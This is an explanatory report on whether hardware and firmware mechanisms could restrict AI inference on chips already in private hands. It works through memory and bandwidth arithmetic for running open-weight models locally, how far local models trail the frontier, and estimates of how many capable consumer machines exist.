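# Whether hardware-enabled mechanisms can restrict AI inference on chips already sold

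## What does it mean to restrict inference in hardware?

The AI model behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers called *weights*. During *training*, a cluster of chips processes a very large amount of text and other data, gradually adjusting the weights until the model's output is good enough to use. *Inference* is running the finished model to compute an output from an input, which leaves the weights unchanged. Restricting inference in hardware would mean building something into the chip, or into the low-level software tied to it, that prevents inference, limits it, or reports it to someone else.

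Training and inference can need very different amounts of hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips as an example of what a leading developer uses for training. A company that serves a model to millions of people also fills data centers with chips for inference. The hard case for any hardware control is one person running one of the smaller models, which takes only one computer, often one bought for games or office work.

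### What happens when a downloaded model answers a prompt

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. To answer a user's question, a program on the user's computer first copies the weights from disk into memory. On a gaming PC, the fastest place for them is the memory on the graphics card, next to the graphics processor (GPU), a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units. On Apple's own processors, the GPU and the general-purpose central processor (CPU) share one pool of memory.

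The program then splits the question into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and turns each into a list of numbers. The processor runs these lists through the model's layers, and almost all of that work is multiplication by matrices of weights. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes through the model.

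This loop can run without an internet connection, an account or anyone's permission. It doesn't strictly need a GPU either. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how chip designers are adding circuits for matrix multiplication to CPU cores, partly because moving data between a CPU and separate AI chips causes delays that matter for inference. A control that covered only GPUs would therefore still allow slower inference on CPUs.

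### The parts of a device and who controls them after the sale

Neither the maker nor a government can add circuits to a processor after the chip leaves the factory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sorts the possible changes to an AI chip into four kinds: hardware that the maker integrates into the design, hardware retrofitted later, firmware, and ordinary software. Integrated hardware gives the best security, but it cannot be added to existing chips.

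Memory holds the model's weights during inference, and the owner's software normally controls what goes into it. The exception is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. A retrofitted device could in principle monitor memory from outside, but someone would first have to install it. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging one into a spare expansion slot of a data-center server, since Nvidia lets third-party devices read its accelerators' memory directly. They add that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify what the device reads.

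Firmware is the low-level software that a device loads in order to operate, and a chip's manufacturer can still control which firmware it accepts after the sale. Many chips have Secure Boot, a start-up check that accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, so owners cannot run their own firmware. Some also have rollback protection, which rejects versions numbered below a minimum stored in secure memory. However, owners can often keep their current firmware by declining to install the manufacturer's next version.

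The driver, one level up, is the software in the operating system that translates a program's requests into commands for the GPU. The GPU's maker usually writes it, but it is stored on the owner's disk, so the owner can keep an old version or look for another. Petrie and Aarne draw the line between firmware and software here because people can easily modify or replace software. The program that runs the model is even easier to change, since the owner chose it.

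These mechanisms all depend on the root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds secret keys and checks that firmware is genuine. The maker sets it up at the factory, and the owner ordinarily cannot read or change the keys. Such parts are common in consumer products, where they already enforce rules the owner did not write. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the Secure Enclave in iPhones and MacBooks, which allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems. It also mentions the trusted platform module, a security device that many video games use to prevent cheating. No one has shown that the same parts can enforce a rule about AI.

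The proposals that build on these parts fall into three types. An on-chip license is a signed, expiring permission without which the chip slows down or stops. A firmware lock is a change to the device's signed firmware that blocks or slows certain kinds of work. In remote attestation, the device sends a remote party a signed statement of what hardware and software it is running, which that party uses to decide whether to trust the device with a model, a service or a license.

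### Why anyone would restrict inference

Most of the political interest in these mechanisms comes from export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but once a chip has left the country, the exporter has no reliable way to find out who has it or stop them from using it. CNAS describes how one smuggler got 2,400 AI chips into China. A Malaysian front company bought them through a reseller and put them in a data center in Malaysia, so that any inspector would find them where they were supposed to be, before they went on to China. A chip that stopped working without a valid license would be worth much less to such a buyer, whether for training or inference.

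A second worry is misuse by individuals and small groups. If a capable model's weights are public, a person who wants its help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon only needs to run inference, not train a model. Most of the literature nonetheless presents misuse as a reason to monitor training, because dangerous capabilities come from training.

Companies or states might also agree on limits among themselves. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of states that want to check that powerful models are widely deployed only after someone has evaluated their risks to international security. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments and firms may hand decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors. An agreement to refrain from this would limit inference, because an AI agent carries out a task over many steps by running a model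 repeatedly on the results of its earlier output.

Restricting inference in the cloud requires no new hardware, because a cloud provider knows who its customers are and can close their accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that providers already record how many chip-hours a customer uses, on which kinds of chip, and with how much power and network traffic, because they need the figures for billing and fraud detection. Those records do not cover machines on the customer's own premises. A developer that offers a model only through its own website can likewise refuse requests, but it cannot do so for copies of the weights that people have downloaded. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own hardware, neither the cloud provider nor the developer can intervene, so a regulator can act only on the user or the device.

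### Where the proposals came from

Early proposals for restricting AI through hardware focused on training in data centers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that firmware on AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in memory, so that an inspector could later check whether a large training run had followed agreed rules. The design explicitly excludes consumer devices. In October 2023, while tightening its export controls, the US Department of Commerce asked industry for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models with worrying capabilities. The request, which did not mention inference, suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls.

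Two think tanks published on the subject in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* introduced the concept of "on-chip governance mechanisms" and proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required an operating license, that license was current. Ten days later, RAND released a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors that introduced the term *hardware-enabled governance mechanisms*, soon shortened to hardware-enabled mechanisms. RAND's summary, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes two mechanisms for limiting the uses of high-performance US-designed chips, both intended to support export controls.

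CNAS describes hardware-enabled mechanisms as secure components embedded in AI chips or related hardware, which suggests new products. O'Gara and colleagues also count changes to firmware or drivers that rely on security features the hardware already has. Only this wider definition includes mechanisms that can be added to chips already sold without physically modifying them.

The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which places an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that checks its work against a set of rules. A first memo appeared in 2024, and three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA followed in April 2025. Later work has moved further toward new chip designs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across upcoming generations of chips.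 Each block would check for authorization on its own. The paper describes firmware as the quicker but weaker way to build an off-switch.

Almost all of these papers focus on a narrow set of chips and explain why. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would barely affect anyone else. CNAS wanted its mechanisms mainly on data-center chips already under export control, and allowed for limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs only if those came under export control too. That was plausible. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in May 2024, noted that some gaming GPUs suit demanding AI work and were largely exempt from the controls.

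This literature discusses inference only briefly. O'Gara and colleagues mention that licenses could cover training or inference if the risk justified it. Their other enforcement method, a cap on how many chips can work together at high speed, is meant to stop large training runs without affecting small-scale training and inference.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of the three flexHEG reports, has the fullest treatment of consumer hardware. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They accept that malicious actors could go on using these cards for inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). This doesn't worry them much because they think such actors would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models, which would stay inside controlled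 data centers. The argument is sound for models whose weights are secret, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models, because users already have the weights.

### What a control on a sold chip has to do

A control on a chip that someone already owns must reach the device, identify the restricted use, and stay in place even if the owner wants to remove it.

How easily a chip can be modified after sale depends mostly on who holds it. For data-center chips, Aarne and Petrie imagine a census followed by the recall and retrofit of some fraction of the stock. They think the census is feasible because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips, in a limited number of large sites, and keep export records. For consumer GPUs, they expect a recall to be impractical, and they doubt that restrictions on new sales would hamper malicious actors much while the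 old cards remain in use. That leaves an update over the internet, which works only if the maker is willing to sign it, the machine is online, and the owner either installs it or cannot refuse it.

Identifying the restricted use is harder for inference than for training. A frontier training run is recognizable because it keeps a great many chips near full load for a long time while they exchange data in characteristic patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers have distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, but this was in cooperative cloud environments, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguise their workloads. One graphics card answering one person's questions offers far fewer clues, because it multiplies matrices in bursts, as it would when running a game that uses a neural network to sharpen its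 picture.

Even a perfect detector of inference would not identify which inference is harmful. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of searching a computer system for vulnerabilities. The computation is the same whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them, and nothing on the chip reveals which. A license that stops the whole device removes the need to identify what the chip is running, but it also stops games and video editing.

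How firmly a control must resist removal depends on who wants to remove it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) says there should be no technically viable way to bypass the check without destroying the device, even through sophisticated physical tampering. CNAS warned that commercial security features generally do not meet such a standard, because their designers did not plan for well-resourced attackers with physical access to the hardware. Ansari argues for the more modest goal of hardware on which tampering leaves traces, modeled on international nuclear inspections. That could work for a data center that inspectors visit, but it is much less useful for a home computer that no one will inspect.

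Rules on local inference can also be defeated by compromising fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking an agreed norm on AI development would require compromising a large number of chips, whereas a few are enough to break one on deployment or fine-tuning, though only on a small scale. A developer who removes the restriction from one chip in a cluster of 100,000 gains almost nothing, but someone who removes it from the only GPU in a gaming PC can run any model that fits on it. If the removal method is software, other owners can download it too.

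## How much hardware does a capable model need?

To run an open-weight model at home, a computer needs enough memory to hold the model, and that memory has to deliver the weights to the processor fast enough to produce text at a useful speed. Simple arithmetic gives both limits for any model and device, and shows why a gaming card from 2020 can run a good model from 2026.

### Fitting the model into memory

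Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which for this purpose means its weights. The memory it needs is roughly:

*gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + cache + overhead*

Developers usually publish a model's weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a model with 35 billion parameters needs 70 GB of memory for the weights alone. That is more than twice the 32 GB on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top-of-the-line gaming card.

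*Quantization* shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit scheme, a program divides the weights into small groups and gives each group a scale factor, say 0.1. It then divides each weight by its group's factor and rounds the result to a whole number from −8 to 7. A weight of 0.23 becomes 2, which the computer turns back into 0.2 during inference. This shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size but introduces a small error in most weights.

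In practice the file shrinks a little less than that, because the scale factors take up space and people often leave some layers unquantized. ConfamNode's *Qwen3.5 9B quantized.w4a16* (2026), a 4-bit copy of a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, keeps the image encoder and some other parts at their original precision. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses 0.54 bytes per weight as typical for 4-bit models. At that rate, the 35-billion-parameter model needs 18.9 GB for its weights.

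The cache holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far (the *context*), so the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB for the cache at a context of 8,000 tokens, and about 2 GB for the GPU's own software. On those assumptions, a 24 GB card can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card can hold one of about 40 billion. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI estimated that the cache for an answer of that length takes about 16 GB.

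Newer designs need much less memory. Alibaba's latest small model combines linear and sparse attention to save memory on long texts, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas older designs keep a record of every token. A 4-bit copy of the model's April 2026 predecessor already fit comfortably on a Mac with 36 GB of memory, with room for a context of more than 128,000 tokens, according to the blog post *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (2026). On a 24 GB card, the weights and overhead of such a model take about 21 GB, which leaves 3 GB for the cache. That would be too little under Epoch AI's 2025 assumptions, but it is enough for a useful context in a model with a compact cache.

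### How fast the model can run

For every token, the processor has to fetch weights from memory. It does only two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, before it needs the next one. When a single person is using the model, the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so the ceiling on speed is:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a 24 GB gaming card that went on sale in September 2020, has a bandwidth of 936 GB per second. A *dense* model uses all of its weights for every token, so to run one with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits, the card must read 16.2 GB per token. This takes at least 17 milliseconds, which limits the card to 58 tokens a second. Each token also requires about 60 billion arithmetic operations, which the card could do in under 2 milliseconds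 at its rated speed of about 36 trillion a second.

A firmware lock that halved the chip's arithmetic speed would barely slow one person's conversation with a local model, because the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The lock would have to cut arithmetic speed about tenfold, or slow down the memory, to slow the text noticeably. Halving arithmetic speed would have more effect on long prompts. The computer can process all of a prompt's tokens in one pass and use each weight many times, so arithmetic speed determines how long the user waits for the first word.

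*Mixture-of-experts* models get around the bandwidth limit by reading only part of their weights for each token. Each of their layers contains many small blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Alibaba's new model has 256 experts and uses eight of them per token, plus one that every token shares, according to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese news report. The "A3B" in the model's name means that about 3 billion parameters are active at a time. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones, but each pass reads only about 1.6 GB.

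### Three models on real machines

The table applies the speed formula to three machines, using 0.54 bytes per weight. The Mac has Apple's M4 Pro chip, and the office PC has dual-channel DDR4 memory and no graphics card.

| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling, 35 billion parameters with 3 billion active | Ceiling, dense model with 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with an RTX 3090 (2020), 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 578 tokens/s | 58 tokens/s |
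| Mac with an M4 Pro (2024), 48 GB | 273 GB/s | 169 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s |
| Office PC, 32 GB | 51 GB/s | 32 tokens/s | 3 tokens/s |

Measured speeds are well below these ceilings but still fast. *Qwen's coding model came last. Then I read its answers* (Bartlett, 2026) reports 190 tokens a second on an RTX 3090 for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active. That is a little over a third of the formula's ceiling of about 525. Bartlett's longer write-up, InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060*, reports that the same model ran about five times as fast as the dense Qwen3.6-27B, which implies roughly 38 tokens a second for the dense model, against a ceiling of 64.

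If speed depended only on reading the weights, the mixture-of-experts model would be eight times as fast. It is probably slower than that because choosing experts, reading the cache and starting many small calculations also take time, and these steps make up a larger share of the total when reading the weights takes only two milliseconds. Even so, most people read far more slowly than either model writes. The office PC would also run below its ceiling and would process a long prompt slowly, but it could probably run the mixture-of-experts model at reading speed without a GPU.

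Software can also speed up generation on hardware that people already own. In *multi-token prediction*, a small extra part of the model guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Bartlett measured speed gains of 28 to 42 percent on an RTX 3090, and oaoage reports 22 percent on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Data centers also get more tokens from each reading of the weights, by answering many users in the same pass.

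Alibaba's newest model may not need to fit entirely on a graphics card. According to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, the model has 2 billion parameters for predicting several tokens at once and roughly 20 billion in what are called "n-gram embeddings", in addition to its main 35 billion. At 4 bits, all 57 billion or so would take up about 31 GB, too much for an RTX 3090. But n-gram embeddings are a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, and the model needs only a few entries at each step. A program could therefore keep the table in the PC's ordinary memory and put the rest on the card. Alibaba says a quantized version runs smoothly on a single consumer graphics card, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Chinese news report that does not name the card.

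The best open-weight models are far larger. Amazon released one of them, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), it has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. At 4 bits its weights take up 594 GB, so just holding them would take 25 RTX 3090s.

An owner could leave the weights on a solid-state drive and read them as needed. Each token requires reading about 30 GB, and a fast drive delivers about 7 GB a second, so one token would take around four seconds. A reasoning model's answer of 20,000 tokens would take almost a day.

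The Mac Studio that Apple began selling in March 2025 with 512 GB of shared memory comes closer. It has a bandwidth of 819 GB per second and sold for about $9,500. Ergo would not fit at 4 bits, but at 3 bits its weights would take up about 410 GB, and it could generate at most about 40 tokens a second. Epoch AI warns that such extreme quantization tends to reduce output quality considerably. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would not fit on that machine even at 3 bits.

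### What the models that fit can do

An RTX 3090 can run much better models than it could two years ago. One common test is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25 percent. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36 percent in June 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 71 percent in July 2025. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* gives Alibaba's own figure of 86.0 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from April 2026. All three models fit on the card at 4 bits, although testers normally score the full-precision versions. A rule that exempted devices below a fixed level of performance would therefore let exempt devices run more capable AI every year.

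Tests of agents are a better guide to what someone could delegate to a local model. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in public software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks it to complete tasks on a command line. According to Alibaba's figures, reported by The Decoder, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 73.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 51.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a dense model of similar size, scores 52.0 and 42.9 percent. The blog post *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* puts Alibaba's SWE-bench result within 10 percent of the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model that Anthropic had released two months earlier.

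Several newer models also fit on one consumer device. Alibaba released the dense Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy works on a 24 GB RTX 3090, though 32 GB leaves more memory to spare. Qwen4-35B-A3B followed on December 4. Alibaba says it beats a popular dense model of the previous generation on 10 of 12 core tests and leads the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash on several tests of agents and professional work.

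People who use local models for real work give mixed reports. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, calls the dense Qwen3.6-27B the first local model that makes sense to him as a general intelligence. He recommends running it on a MacBook or an Nvidia gaming card, though it made his laptop uncomfortably hot. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using Qwen models in his small software company. His workstation graphics card, which has more memory than any gaming card, paid for itself in two or three months. He still does not trust the models to work unsupervised, because they get stuck in endless loops and make things up. He found both faults most common in copies quantized to fit a consumer GPU.

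A model that scores well on benchmarks can also fail to complete real tasks. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 26 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that the model beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks and generates about 200 tokens a second on two RTX 3090s. But it did worse than Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work, because it read the code and never edited a file.

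A benchmark can also understate a model's ability. In Bartlett's tests, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 61 percent on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, against 84 percent for Qwen3.6-27B. He read the answers and found that two-thirds of the failures were correct code followed by an explanation, which his test program could not run. The two models tied on a second set of problems.

Small differences in reliability matter much more on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 13 percent. Real agents correct some of their errors, but the accumulation of errors is one reason a local model that looks nearly as good as a commercial one on short questions can be much worse on long tasks.

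### How far local models trail the frontier

New capabilities usually appear first in closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service or a cloud provider. Open-weight models catch up later, and models small enough to run on one consumer device take longer still. These delays determine how much warning a regulator has before a dangerous capability reaches home computers.

Epoch AI's most recent general estimate for the first step is in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test was lenient because an open model counted as caught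 up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

Raschka, whose figure is newer, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. A measurement taken soon after a release therefore understates the average gap.

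Other methods give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluation group METR to compare the length of the tasks that models can complete, and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend in Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the gap would close on December 3. He doubted this result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. He was right to doubt it, since Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on that date.

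The lag also depends on the capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, half a year or more behind in cybersecurity. Even so, in a study summarized on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

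The August 2025 study is the newest on Epoch AI's list for the second step, to a single consumer device. It covered models that fit entirely on one RTX 4090 or 5090 at 4 bits. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the scores of the best such models and another to those of the best models of any kind, then measured the average time between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's main index, about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. These figures measure the whole delay from the frontier to a gaming card, so the open-weight lag should not be added to them.

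Epoch AI's 2026 data allow a rough update. The hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released on February 25, 2026, scores 144.9 on the Capabilities Index, below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, released on April 16, 2025. By Raschka's method, the small model was at least ten months behind when it came out. This result falls within the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found in 2025, but the two scores' margins of error overlap widely, and a 4-bit copy would probably do somewhat worse than the hosted model.

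All of these lags are probably underestimates, because developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI considers this more likely for small open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, including private ones whose questions are secret, which makes it possible to check for such tuning. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The analysis covered open models of every size, so it does not measure how much the scores of small models in particular are inflated.

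If the 2025 range still holds, a model as capable as the best public model of December 2026 would run on a single gaming card between June and December 2027. If the private tests are more accurate and the wait is about four months longer, that would happen between October 2027 and April 2028. The card could be one its owner has had for years, if it has enough memory.

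## How many suitable machines are already in private hands?

Roughly 8 million to 50 million privately owned computers can hold a 30-billion-parameter model in fast memory. Around 100 million or more can run a smaller model, or can run a model like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B slowly. Nobody publishes a count of either group, so any estimate has to combine company statements, a monthly survey of PC gamers and, for some classes of machine, guesswork.

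### Gaming graphics cards

NVIDIA (2025) reports that more than 200 million gamers and creators use its GeForce graphics processors (GPUs). The number of cards could be higher or lower, because some people own several and some families share one. NVIDIA (2024) puts the installed base of GPUs that run CUDA, its software for general computing on graphics chips, in the hundreds of millions, but this includes GPUs in workstations and data centers.

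The best guide to AMD's share is the Steam Hardware Survey, a monthly sample of users' machines run by Valve, which owns the Steam game store. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, gives the November 2026 shares as 72.3 percent for Nvidia, 19.2 percent for AMD and 8 percent for Intel. If Nvidia's 200 million users are 72.3 percent of the total, there are about 277 million gaming PCs, of which about 53 million have AMD graphics. Some of those have no separate card, only graphics built into the main processor. A more cautious total than 277 million is the 132 million monthly users that Valve reported for 2021, although Steam has grown since.

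The survey also records how much memory each graphics processor has, but these results change too quickly to be accurate. The share of machines with 16 GB was 6.8 percent in August 2025 (TechRadar, 2026), 25.90 percent by July 2026 (HotHardware) and 17.07 percent by November (HardverFokusz.hu, *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya*, 2026). Graphics memory is soldered in place, so a fall of almost nine points in four months must come from the survey rather than from a change in what people own.

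HotHardware suspected a quirk in how Valve's program reads memory, because cheaper cards with 8 or 12 GB still dominated the list of models. The program may be counting ordinary memory that built-in graphics can use. Valve had already acknowledged in February that it misreported the memory of some cards (PC Gamer, 2026). Judd thinks the November swings look like a sampling error or a change in detection.

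The share of machines with 24 GB, enough for a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, is just as unstable. In July, 36 percent of machines had 16 GB or more, which leaves about 10.1 percent with more than 16 GB. In November only 2.32 percent had 24 GB. These two shares give:

*Low case: 132 million × 2.32% ≈ 3 million*

*High case: 277 million × 10.1% ≈ 28 million*

The true number is probably nearer the low case, because the July figures seem to include so much borrowed memory.

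Cards with less memory are still useful. A 16 GB card cannot hold a 35-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but if the model is a mixture of experts, the program can keep some experts in the PC's ordinary memory and run more slowly. The same estimation method gives 26 million to 100 million machines with at least 16 GB of graphics memory. An 8 GB card can hold a 9-billion-parameter model, whose weights take up about 5 GB. The four sizes HardverFokusz.hu lists for November, from 8 to 24 GB, account for 75 percent of machines, or 99 million to 208 million.

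### How a survey of gamers is biased

Steam users have better graphics hardware than most computer owners, so the survey's percentages cannot be applied to office PCs. The survey also misses many machines that people bought for AI. Someone who puts four used RTX 3090s in a Linux server has no reason to install Steam on it. Even if they did, Valve would record only one of the cards, because the survey now lists only the graphics adapter with the most memory in each machine, according to PC Gamer.

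Macs make up about 2.2 percent of the November sample, the remainder after Windows (93.57 percent) and Linux (4.2 percent). That share of the cautious base would be 3 million machines, a tiny fraction of the Macs in use.

The sample also varies. Participation is voluntary, and Valve publishes percentages, not unit counts (tbreak, *Steam Hardware Survey*, 2026). A month with more Chinese-speaking respondents can change which card ranks first, though *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026) rules this out for the latest results. In an extreme case, the RTX 5070's share rose from 2.87 percent in January 2026 to 9.42 percent in February (Khan, *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%*, 2026). In October it was 3.78 percent.

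The ages of the cards are more consistent. In October the RTX 3060, which Nvidia launched in early 2021, had the same share as the RTX 5070, which is four years newer. The GTX 1650, from 2019, was still among the five most common cards in December 2025, according to PCGamesN's *AMD GPUs fight back*. Neither old card has enough memory for a 30-billion-parameter model (the RTX 3060 usually has 12 GB and the GTX 1650 has 4 GB), but the RTX 3060 easily runs a 9-billion-parameter one. A design's age is also a poor guide to when an owner bought the card. Nvidia began selling the 12 GB RTX 3060 again in 2026, tbreak reports, so some cards with this five-year-old design are new purchases.

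### Macs, new AI computers and used server cards

Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018 but still reports revenue. Macs brought in about $168 billion in fiscal years 2021 to 2025, a period that began shortly before the first Macs with Apple silicon went on sale. At $1,400 each, the average price in fiscal 2018, that is 120 million Macs. This total includes some Intel Macs sold early in the period and some Macs that have since broken, but it excludes 2026 sales, so a reasonable range for Apple silicon Macs in use is 100 million to 150 million.

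Most of these Macs have too little memory. The cheapest models came with 8 GB until late 2024, then with 16 GB until March 2026, when Apple launched the MacBook Neo with 8 GB. A model shares memory with the operating system and other programs, so 32 GB is a realistic minimum for a 35-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Apple doesn't disclose what share of buyers pay for that much. If 5 to 15 percent do, 5 million to 22 million Macs are suitable.

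Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) describes four Mac Studios that together ran Muse Spark Open, a model with nearly a trillion parameters, at more than 36 tokens a second. A small company could buy such a cluster and run it without renting space in a data center.

PC makers have started to copy Apple's shared-memory design. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) lists Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo desktops, along with laptops built on Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, all with up to 128 GB of memory. Nvidia announced RTX Spark only in June 2026, and Ackerman writes that the high-end systems can cost up to $6,000. No company has published sales figures. Between 100,000 and 1 million machines seems plausible, since a million at $4,000 each would already mean $4 billion in sales.

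Used data-center cards are the hardest class to count. The research firm TechInsights estimates that Nvidia shipped about 2.6 million data-center GPUs in 2022. If 5 million cards with at least 24 GB of memory are now old enough for their first owners to replace, and 2 to 20 percent of them have gone to individuals and small firms, that makes 100,000 to 1 million cards. Buyers often have to add a fan, because these cards rely on the server's airflow.

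High demand for computing is keeping many older chips in data centers. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that cloud prices for the company's 2020 generation of chips, Ampere, had risen (Tom's Hardware, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) says its older products stay useful for so long partly because software updates keep making them faster. When owners do replace their Ampere servers, large numbers of cards with 40 or 80 GB of memory will reach the resale market.

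### From all devices to capable ones

The table brings these estimates together for machines that can hold a model of about 30 billion parameters at 4 bits in fast memory.

| Class | Devices in use | Share with enough memory | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PCs with Nvidia or AMD graphics | 132–277 million | 2.3–10.1% | 3 million | 28 million |
| Apple silicon Macs | 100–150 million | 5–15% (assumed) | 5 million | 22 million |
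| New computers with 128 GB of shared memory | 0.1–1 million (assumed) | All | 0.1 million | 1 million |
| Used data-center cards with 24 GB or more | 0.1–1 million (assumed) | All | 0.1 million | 1 million |
| **Total** | | | **about 8 million** | **about 52 million** |

For simplicity, the first row includes PCs with Intel graphics, which are too few to matter at this level of precision. The Mac row is the least reliable of the large rows because its range depends on an assumption about memory upgrades. Even if the low case is double the true number, there would still be 4 million machines.

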